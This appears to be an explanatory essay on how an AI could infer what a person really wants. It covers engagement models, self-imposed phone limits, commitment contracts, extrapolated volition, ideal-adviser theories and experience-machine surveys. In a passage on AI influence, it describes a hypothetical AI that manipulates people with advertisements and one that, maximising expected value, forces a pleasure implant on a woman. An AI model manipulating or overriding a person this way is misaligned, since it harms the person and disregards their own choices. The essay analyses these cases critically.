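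Social media platforms make similar inferences about billions of people, mostly from what they click and watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away. Their model leaves out the profit motive and assumes the platform sincerely wants to help its users.

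The user in the model goes through a stream of items, such as videos, and has two systems for deciding whether to continue. After each item, an impulsive system carries the user straight on to the next one with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, a reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. For every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

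A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective system is still interested, the user sees 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the user sees another *p*/(1 − *p*) items only because the impulsive system keeps going, and loses *W* on each. The totals are:

- average length of a session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- average benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

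The unwanted items make the session longer and the benefit smaller. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.80 | 6 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 28 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the last two rows apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, it sees sessions grow steadily to 15 items, at which point the user gains nothing. Beyond that, the user's reflective system expects a loss from every visit, so the platform's most active user deletes the account.

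According to the main theorem, if the content that keeps people longest is not the content that benefits them most, then the more engaging content is either more moreish, or it holds the reflective system's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement leaves users nearly as well off as they could be.

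So the platform needs information from outside the session. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are, then checking whether longer sessions go with higher or lower satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and later falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. But it should not just minimise unwanted time, because people who never visit spend no unwanted time there, and content that is a little moreish may be worth more to users overall.

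Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the reflective system holds a person's real preferences. They also leave out habit, so in their model a month of heavy use doesn't make use the next month more likely.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Someone who asks for a lock on their own phone is acting in advance against what they expect to do. Lunch routes and session lengths can't provide this kind of evidence. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested such limits in an experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers between spring and summer 2020. Of the 2,053 people who reached the start of the treatments, 1,938 finished.

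The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, and some people received both. One was a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which people reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

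The other treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. After having the limits for three weeks, people would on average give up $4.20 to keep them for another three.

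Allcott and colleagues built a model to estimate how much app use people would reject in advance. In the model, temptation makes an app more appealing at the moment of use but not beforehand. If the model leaves out habit, removing temptation cuts use by 22 minutes a day, the same amount as the limits did. But use driven by temptation also strengthens the habit of using the app, and when the model includes this effect, the reduction rises to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The estimate depends on assumptions about demand and about how fast habits fade. It also comes from volunteers early in the pandemic, although it rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the American population.

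An average of 31% is a poor guide to any one person. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems account for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. An assistant that cut everyone's screen time by a third would be wrong about many of them.

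People can use something more than they would like and still be much better off with it. In the brief, Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, but they cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users. They also warn that short videos have become far more popular since 2020, so the size of the problem may have changed.

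Smoking provides a harder test, because the craving is stronger and the limit costs money. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account. Customers paid in for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, without interest, and those who failed lost it to charity. Eleven percent of the smokers signed up. They deposited an average of 550 pesos (about $11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

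Smokers who received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass a surprise test after a year, when no deposits were at stake. This is a large effect, because only about 9% to 15% of the control group had quit, depending on how one counts the people who missed the test. Karlan and Zinman disclose that Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts online and that Zinman advised it.

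### When the limit is the mistake

Treating a limit someone set for themselves as a statement of their values assumes that they knew better when they set it than when they later want it gone, which may be false.

People may set limits out of confusion or to please the researcher. Mariana Carrera and colleagues found that both can inflate demand for commitment contracts. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting limits for 12 weeks, rather than making a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Those who used the limits also tended to be those who said they wanted to cut down, and 24% valued the bonus above an equivalent payment because it would give them a reason to use their phones less. This evidence addresses confusion fairly well, but is less reassuring about the researchers' influence, because they walked participants through setting limits to match their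 stated ideal and expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

A person can also know what they value but misjudge what they can manage. Of the smokers who signed the contract, 66% failed to quit and forfeited their deposits. Giné and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one explanation. Another is that some smokers knew their chances and used the contract to make themselves try seriously, which can make later success more likely. Those who failed had also deposited less than those who quit.

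The limit may also express the wrong values, or values the person no longer has. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) considers people whose preferences change between gathering information and making a decision. The earlier preferences seem the right standard for judging how well things went for them if temptation caused the change, and the later ones if illness or parenthood did. For example, a woman who limits herself to 20 minutes of messaging a day might move abroad, where messages are how she keeps in touch with her mother, and start asking for more time every evening. Her requests alone would look the same as those of someone giving in to temptation.

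The phone experiment provides some evidence about who was right. People with limits reported less compulsive use and a smaller gap between their actual and ideal screen time. But the limits had no statistically significant effect on overall well-being, and neither treatment significantly affected happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. So the limits gave people more of the control they had asked for. The lack of a clear effect on happiness matters only if happiness is what they wanted from the limits, and many may just have wanted more time in the evening for other things.

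A limit that somebody renews in a calm moment, after living both with it and without it, is much better evidence of what they want than one they set in a fit of shame. If their circumstances change, the AI has a reason to ask again. Getting a phone limit wrong does little harm, but the harm may be greater with a self-binding directive, in which a person tells others in advance to overrule their later requests.

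### When the AI can change the behaviour it learns from

An AI that works for Anna also influences her. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes that they buy the products, and infers that they really like what they bought. They treat coercive brain surgery, which they call a form of human wireheading, as an extreme version of the same thing.

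After such an operation, Anna seeks only the current. She may be as rational as ever, with values that now include loving the implant, or her values may be unchanged and the operation may have taken control of her behaviour. The theorem guarantees that both explanations fit everything she does. The second looks right if the AI forced the surgery on her, but the AI can't establish from its observations that it is.

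Uncertainty between these explanations can lead an AI that maximises expected value to choose the operation. Suppose Anna's life without the implant scores 60 by her present values. With the implant she keeps her job and most of her friendships, so her life scores 58 by those values, but it scores 100 by the values the implant gives her, which are very easy to satisfy. If the AI assigns a one in ten chance to the new values being the right standard, the operation has an expected score of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 58 = 62.2. The AI chooses to operate, although it is 90% confident that her present values are the right standard.

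Armstrong and Mindermann add that if Anna is not fully rational, even an AI that knew her true values for certain could serve those values better by taking control of her behaviour. They define overriding a person as putting them in a situation where they act badly by their own values. But by that definition, an AI also overrides Anna whenever it could have made her perfectly rational and did not. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

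## Predicting what a person would want with more knowledge and reflection

Since Anna's behaviour can't show whether she values the implant, her AI could try to predict what she would want if she understood the implant better, had longer to think, or were more the person she wishes to be. This is called extrapolation. Yudkowsky proposed doing it for everyone alive, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, but most of the steps also make sense for one person.

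### Four changes to an imagined person

The procedure takes people as they are and asks what they would wish after four changes.

When people *know more*, they stop making mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. A program could imitate this by modeling how a person decides, separating the person's values from their factual beliefs, and replacing the beliefs with its own more accurate ones. Yudkowsky outlines this method in a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author. If somebody reaches for a glass of bleach because they think it is water, the corrected model would predict that they reach for water instead. Yudkowsky warns that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, so extracting anyone's values from it would be hard.

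*Thinking faster* also covers thinking longer and better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see a way to get the same banana with three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer it.

People's wants can change as they become *more the people they wished they were*. Fred, for example, gives up his plan to kill Steve when his hatred fades. Such a change can also settle a choice they are torn over. Someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But if they haven't decided what kind of person to become, the prediction gets harder, because hundreds of later choices may depend on that one.

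*Growing up farther together* brings in other people. Yudkowsky did not want to predict what somebody would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell, because people improve partly by influencing one another. For Anna, the AI would have to imagine years of argument with friends, some of whom might have implants themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend the general approach but consider this part especially vulnerable.

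In principle, the AI would use a model of the person to estimate what would happen if somebody put new knowledge into their mind, had them think for a year, or watched their opinions develop over fifty years. It would not do any of these things to the actual person.

To find out what "wiser" means, an AI can first predict what Anna would call wise if she knew more and thought faster, then predict what that wiser version of her would call wise. It cannot start with the wiser Anna, because it would need to know what "wiser" means before it could predict her answer. Each step takes the prediction further from the Anna who exists now.

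Extrapolating a person's wishes is also different from forecasting their future. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, points out that people left to themselves for a thousand years might accidentally put themselves into a state of bliss while trying to modify their own brains. An AI forecasting that future would predict that everyone was content. Extrapolation should therefore include only certain kinds of change, such as learning facts, hearing more arguments and understanding oneself better. If the AI let its imagined Anna get the implant along the way, the implant itself could make her approve of having it.

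### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

*Spread* is the degree to which an extrapolation gives many different answers instead of one. For example, an AI may predict a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, because the answer depends on random events, on facts the AI doesn't know, or on calculations too long to carry out.

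*Muddle* is self-contradiction in what a person wants. For example, someone might not want a banana if they got one, but complain indignantly if they didn't. More accurate prediction reduces spread but not muddle, because the person would object either way.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky put Fred's repudiation of the murder at medium distance, though he suspected that people who routinely modified their own minds would consider the distance short.

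Anna's wishes could fail on any of these measures. The AI may be unable to tell whether she would accept the implant (spread). She might both resent a refusal and regret the operation (muddle). She might grasp the case against the implant in a minute, for instance if it is that the device increases craving without pleasure, or she might need years to appreciate it (distance).

An AI can still help a person whose preferences are inconsistent. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits these choices. A helper could still offer a choice of all three toppings at once and see which the person picks, explain the circle and ask what they want done about it, or let them choose for themselves and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. It would not help to bring a vegetarian pepperoni because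 it would taste best to them. The same objection applies to choosing the implant for Anna because it would feel best.

### Why a "no" needs less certainty than a "yes"

A prediction of what people would want can give an AI a reason to act or a reason to refrain. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Ruling out one narrow range of futures interferes with people less than steering them into one, so it should require less agreement, and the warning may come from predicted versions of people who differ more from their present selves. Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken a "yes" faster than a "no".

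In his example, there is an 80% chance that people's distant, wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Similar rules govern disagreement between people. Blocking an agreement should be easier than creating one, and the strength of a preference matters as well as the number of people who hold it. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled preference among 60%.

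Within two days, Yudkowsky realised that he had confused a first procedure for asking humanity what arrangement it wants with a pleasant society that might result, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". He moved these rules about influence from the procedure to the society. He argued that if the first procedure contained them, people who wanted a better procedure might never gather enough agreement to adopt it, because it is almost impossible to abolish compromise if you have to compromise on how to do it. The rules could return to the first procedure only if they didn't cause that kind of inertia.

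The asymmetry is therefore a provisional idea about a possible future society, and applying it to one person's assistant goes beyond what Yudkowsky proposed. His reason for demoting it is weaker for an assistant, since Anna or the designers can change the assistant's rules later. But the asymmetry's appeal depends on "no" being the choice that keeps options open.

### A hundred simulated Annas

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Anna's AI can run a hundred simulated versions of her, which differ in details it isn't sure about. It explains the facts about the implant to each version, and 80 refuse it while 20 accept. It then simulates decades of further growth, without an implant, for each version. Now 50 refuse, 40 accept and 10 are undecided.

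The first-round refusals are at short distance, because they follow from an explanation Anna could hear this afternoon. The second round is at medium distance or beyond, and its spread is much larger.

If the real Anna has never mentioned the implant, then under the asymmetry the AI must not book the operation or nudge her towards it. Forty acceptances in a hundred are far too few to justify either. Even 80 would be doubtful if the simulated Annas had reasons that the real Anna couldn't yet follow, as with the cheesecake.

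If she asks for the operation, the asymmetry allows the AI to wait before booking it and to tell her that she will probably change her mind once she knows more. The 80 early refusals are enough to justify this. The 50 later refusals are a further but weaker reason, and the 40 later acceptances don't cancel it, because a distant "yes" counts for less than a distant "no".

Yudkowsky gave no thresholds, but simple arithmetic shows why they might differ. Suppose that delaying an operation Anna would have wanted on reflection costs her 1 unit, and that carrying out an irreversible one she would have refused costs her 9. If *p* is the probability that she would refuse on reflection, then:

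- expected cost of operating now = 9*p*
- expected cost of delaying = 1 − *p*

Delay is better whenever *p* is more than 0.1, so it is justified in both rounds. But suppose the AI plans to refuse permanently, and losing the implant for life would be as bad for Anna as having it wrongly. The threshold then rises to 0.5, and the second round, with 50 refusals and 10 undecided, no longer shows whether refusing is better. The same figures therefore support a delay much more strongly than a permanent ban.

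The AI can also test the first round by explaining the facts to the real Anna. If she still wants the implant, she may be like the 20 simulated Annas who accepted it. If the simulated Annas differed because the AI didn't know what she values, her answer is better evidence than the 80 refusals. If they differed by chance, such as because of their mood or what they had been reading, she could refuse next week, so the AI should ask again on another day.

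Suppose Anna keeps saying yes. The totals don't show whether an informed "yes" tends to last, because they don't show what happened to the 20 simulated Annas who accepted at first. All 20 may have kept accepting, joined by 20 who had refused. Or all 20 may have switched to refusing, while 40 who had refused switched to accepting. Both histories end with 50 refusals, 40 acceptances and 10 undecided. To tell them apart, the AI would have to follow each simulated Anna from one round to the next.

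### Why the procedure starts with everybody

Yudkowsky objected to starting with a system that extrapolates each person separately and gives them what they would want, though he accepted that humanity might end up with one. People who begin with a collective procedure can use it to choose an individual one, but an individual procedure gives them no way to revise the rules about how one person's wishes affect another's. Any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

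The programmers would also have to decide who counts as an individual. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, and extrapolating the baby's mind alone might produce something very different from one. People with Alzheimer's disease might not want what others would call a rescue. Yudkowsky expected most people to think that a baby should grow up, but he wanted humanity to decide this.

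His view had changed since *Creating Friendly AI*, which banned altering anyone without consent. He said he had once ruled out even the smallest nonconsensual touch, but was no longer sure. When a questioner objected that a majority could now coerce a minority, he admitted it and gave an example of how it might go wrong. If only 20% of people cared about fairness, he said, the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them.

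He still refused to write a list of rights into the procedure, saying that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong. He would allow only a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off, but not adjust it.

Yudkowsky opposed trying to prevent bad outcomes by extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. He argued that the judgement that compassion is better than hatred also comes from human minds, so the procedure already includes it as part of people's wish to be better. Programmers who selected the good emotions themselves would replace everyone else's judgement with their own. In the wireheading case, programmers who counted pleasure as a good emotion could tilt every extrapolation towards the implant.

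If the honest procedure produced something terrible, Yudkowsky thought the programmers might abandon it and try another starting point, such as an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism. He would allow them three attempts. A choice among three outcomes gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), and needing more attempts would show they were incompetent. Arbital treats the whole proposal as too difficult for a first advanced AI, which should do some limited task instead.

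### Philosophers' ideal advisers

Philosophers used similar ideas long before anyone thought of applying them to AI, mainly to explain what makes something good for a person. According to crazy88, Henry Sidgwick considered in 1874 whether a man's future good is what he would now desire if he foresaw all the consequences of every choice open to him. John Rawls and John Harsanyi later proposed versions that added careful reasoning.

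According to Loeb (1995), such theories combine the intuition that a person's good must have some connection with what moves them with the intuition that desires formed with full knowledge of the facts are better than those formed in ignorance.

Many philosophers ask what a person's better-informed self would *advise* them to do, because copying that self's own desires doesn't work. Somebody who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Similarly, a fully informed Anna would have no use for the clinic's brochure, though she might want the real Anna to read it.

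Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, used this idea to defend the view that there are facts about value. He imagines an idealised version of a person A, called A+, and asks what A+ would want A to want. Metapsychology's review of his later book, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, explains that the answer depends on facts about the actual A, especially how A is disposed to respond. So different things can be good for two people with different dispositions, without either person being mistaken. If Railton is right, there could be a fact about whether the implant is good for Anna, even though it would be bad for her sister.

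Railton wanted to explain what a person's good is, and a single clear counterexample can refute such an explanation. Anna's AI only needs to estimate her good. crazy88 and the co-author argue that objections to ideal-adviser theories may therefore be less serious for extrapolation, which can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

### Whether the adviser has any authority

Connie Rosati questions why anyone should listen to such an adviser in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She begins with choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one, in which people come to value different things. Norlin's (1995) review of the article illustrates Rosati's objection with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this hurts them, her adviser must empathise with them. But the woman may have little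 empathy, in which case she has no reason to care what the empathetic adviser wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it.

David Sobel wrote that the human limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For example, Anna may treasure an evening with friends partly because she has few free evenings. An adviser with unlimited time and perfect memory might not see what was special about it.

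Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about a person's options. An adviser who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing remains recognisably the same person, and Rosati might accept the theory in that form. In the 1997 thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's motivations already include their ideals. The unempathetic woman might wish she were kinder, and then the adviser's empathy would appeal to a motivation she already has.

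Yudkowsky, by contrast, claims no authority for the extrapolation. He wrote that if humanity's extrapolated volition disagreed with him, he would be under no obligation to change his mind. But he didn't think the horror of people today should count as a decisive objection either, because a good future is sure to contain something that appals them. Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

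These replies allow Anna's AI to use a simulation of an informed Anna as a source of arguments. If the simulated Anna refuses the implant because it would dull her interest in her work, the AI can give the real Anna that reason and let her judge it. If the AI can't express the reason in terms that mean anything to her, the replies don't weaken Rosati's objection.

### Comparing lives that nobody could live together

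Rosati's second objection is that no adviser could judge all the lives open to a person. Liquorice and peach ice cream are easy to compare because eating one doesn't change a person's tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that it would have no settled personality from which to prefer either. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that an adviser who could judge all these lives is very hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

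In 1994, Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's judgement of the next. If an adviser lived every life in turn, its verdict would depend on the order. Sobel therefore considered an adviser who forgets each life before living the next and recovers all its memories at the end. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the memories of so many lives might drive the adviser insane.

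The implant is a particularly bad case. Anna might find every later life flat if she lived the implanted one first, but if she lived it last, she might be horrified to have lost interest in everything else. With amnesia between lives, she would judge them all together at the end, when the memory of overwhelming pleasure might outweigh the rest.

crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, starting at different ages and developing in different ways, and these versions vote and trade with one another. No member has to live more than one life, so nobody needs amnesia. This also answers another of Sobel's objections, that a person's ideal selves at different times may give conflicting advice.

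The parliament creates other problems. No member can compare all the lives, and someone must choose the members. If most of the available versions of a person have gone mad, a random selection gives a parliament made up mostly of mad members. For Anna, the designers would have to decide how many seats go to versions with implants. A commenter under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when philosophers don't accept it as a solution to conflicts between people.

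The rules for trading are risky too. In Bostrom's original scheme, the members bargain knowing that a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if talks fail. Yudkowsky, in a note he added to Arbital in 2023, credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in this scheme. Suppose that 1% of the members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that the rest value hell at −100 and a good future at +1. Failed talks would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 on average to the rest, which is worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm.

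In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky replies with a method that doesn't require living the lives. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that fact as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather it use his *present* values to evaluate the possible future, including the new desires he would have in it. With this method, Anna's adviser can know that the implanted Anna would be delighted without sharing her delight. The method gives priority to the values she has before the change, which is open to dispute.

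Sobel's last objection was that an ideal self, used to a far better existence, might think the ordinary person better off dead. Yudkowsky attributed this to a known bias in human judgement. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so the ideal self would see an ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with its own. An AI would have to remove this bias anyway, because it makes people's preferences inconsistent. Another commenter thought it would be more sensible for the ideal self to advise raising the ordinary person to its own level.

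Sobel's argument also assumes that the adviser must be infallible. gwern's *Against Utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, rejects this assumption because no method of making moral decisions could be infallible. gwern cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. People can't rank ice creams perfectly either, but they still have good reasons for choosing one.

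The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in the same summary, raises a different difficulty. People check that a watch works properly because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to keep the battery charged. Similarly, if a person's good is nothing more than what they would want, it is unclear why an informed want should count for more than an uninformed one. For an AI, the simplest answer is that people generally care about what they would want if they were better informed. *On the limits of idealized values* notes that they often ask what they would think if they understood a situation better or if an emotion weren't blinding them. Anna's AI can ask whether she wants it to consider what she would want if she knew more.

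### Whether different people's answers would agree

Yudkowsky's proposal also requires at least some agreement between people. The philosopher Michael Smith took on a similar task in his book *The Moral Problem*. He held that what people have reason to do depends on what they would desire if they were fully rational (Hubin 1999, *Converging on values*). He thought that such reasons exist only if the desires of fully rational people would converge, and he was fairly confident that they would. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argued that Smith had not adequately justified either claim. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects another part of the book, its account of what makes basic desires open to rational criticism, and looks for a better account in the nature of agency.

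Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which the procedure would correct. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine two people who want to worship different gods, and whose desires move somewhat closer when they learn that neither god exists. Yudkowsky also suggested that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He offered this as a possibility, and insisted that nobody should force the procedure to find agreement and that "Humanity does not want anything in this sense" had to be a possible result.

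In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought Yudkowsky's procedure would likely fail to find a single volition. A prediction is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and there may be no single volition that fits them all. If the procedure then shuts itself down, as Yudkowsky intended, somebody else could still build a superintelligence by another method. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky discouraged his readers from the political engagement that might have prevented this. Yudkowsky's essay had no real answer to that, since it described what to do with an AI if his own project came first.

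Hibbard also objected that the theory assumes human history has a final state. This is less convincing, because Yudkowsky presented his procedure as a first step that people could replace. Agreement also doesn't have to cover everything. Arbital distinguishes between being killed by a runaway machine, which nearly everyone would reject, and the choice of pizza toppings, which an AI should leave alone. Whether Anna gets an implant in her own head may be more like the choice of toppings, in which case humanity's volition might require only that nobody force one on her.

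Hibbard proposed an AI that would recognise human happiness and learn to bring about as much of it as possible over the long term. He found it absurd to suppose that a superintelligence would confuse happy people with pictures of smiling faces. Even if he is right, a machine that correctly measured long-term happiness could still send Anna to the clinic, because she would be a real person and her happiness would be genuine.

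### How accurate a prediction could be

Predicting one person's considered wishes is in some ways harder than predicting humanity's. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might be 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposal on reflection, without being able to say what any particular person would decide. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a large population, but Anna's AI can't rely on this because it is predicting the wishes of only one person.

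Running more simulations reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes in the model of Anna. If 80 of 100 simulated Annas refuse, the margin of error from chance is about eight percentage points. With 10,000 simulations, it falls below one point. But if the model underestimates how much Anna loves her work, all 10,000 simulations share that mistake, and the margin of error doesn't account for it.

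More detailed models might help, but a simulation detailed enough to predict Anna reliably could itself be a person. Yudkowsky accepted that banning conscious simulations might limit accuracy for individuals, and worried that it could also bias the results. Anna's case would raise this issue immediately, because the AI might simulate her with the implant and then switch the simulation off.

Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to get better information from neuroscience. The brain appears to have a deliberate system that evaluates actions by their expected results, and cruder systems that repeat whatever worked before. If the deliberate system is more consistent, researchers might be able to read a person's values from it and treat the others' influence as error. Muehlhauser and Helm described this as only a preliminary step. It also relies on the assumption that people would side with their deliberate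 system on reflection, much as Kleinberg and colleagues assumed about social media users.

Anna's AI could at least test its predictions about the near future. Before explaining a choice to her, it could record how likely it thinks she is to change her mind, then compare the forecast with what she does. Over a hundred forecasts of 80%, she should change her mind about 80 times. If she does so only 55 times, the AI is overestimating how well it knows her and should give less weight to its predictions of what she would refuse. The AI couldn't use this method to check what she would want after fifty years of growth, and accurate forecasts about insurance policies and holiday bookings wouldn't show that it could predict her view of the implant.

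## Whether people would refuse wireheading, and whether refusing is a mistake

Anna has never faced a choice like the implant, so her AI can't use her past choices to check its prediction that she would refuse. It could look instead at how other people respond to similar offers. Philosophers have been presenting one such offer to their readers since the 1970s, and since 2010 several have counted the answers.

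### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, unaware that they were there and believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences from a large library. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after them.

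Nozick thought people would refuse, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but nobody could say whether someone who had spent years in the tank was brave or kind. And the machine would confine them to a world that other people had made up.

In a 1989 version, which has people plug in for life, Nozick added a comparison with what parents want for their children. Suppose an artist is proud of her work, but the critics only pretend to admire it, her husband is unfaithful and her children secretly detest her. Few parents would want that life for their child, even if she never found out and her life felt wonderful.

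The experience machine and wireheading both use electrodes, but the machine simulates achievements. Its users are pleased because they falsely believe they have, say, finished a novel. Anna's implant would produce the pleasure directly, without any real or simulated achievement. She would see the world as it is and know why she felt so good, so Nozick's objections to deception and to a man-made world don't apply to her. His point that people want to actually do things still applies if constant pleasure leaves her with no wish to do anything.

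The implant also lacks the variety of a simulated life. Someone might enter an experience machine for the adventures and love affairs, yet refuse an implant that only made them feel marvellous. Someone else might object to the machine because it would deceive them, but have no objection to the implant. Surveys about the experience machine are therefore only indirect evidence about wireheading.

### Changing the offer

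Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 students whether they would accept Nozick's original offer, and most refused. Some refused for reasons other than the ones Nozick had in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused ignored some condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% said it would be depressing to come out of the machine every two years.

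People might also refuse because they prefer the situation they are already in, which psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the offer. He asked 72 American students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along. In the version quoted in McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), the operators apologise for connecting the wrong person. The student can return to real life, or stay and have the operators erase the memory of the conversation. De Brigard told one group of 24 that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the third nothing about their real lives.

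The reversed story has its own bias, because it makes the machine the familiar option. Weijers therefore invented a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Weijers asked 82 people which life Boris should choose for his own sake, ignoring the effects on everyone else.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's two lives differ in how pleasant they are as well as in whether they are real. He gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

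In a later survey, reported in *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine that serves only one person. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines. This second group would lose contact with their real loved ones whatever they chose, but inside the machine they would seem to meet improved versions of them.

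In a 2018 study described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so it is more like Anna's implant than the tank is.

| Offer | Researchers | Refused it, or chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, original wording | Weijers | 84% |
| Nozick's machine, short wording | Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
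| Pill | Hindriks and Douven | 47% |
| Permanent machine for one person | Weijers | 58% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | Weijers | 32% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | Weijers | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland | 90% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |

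### Why the answers differ so much

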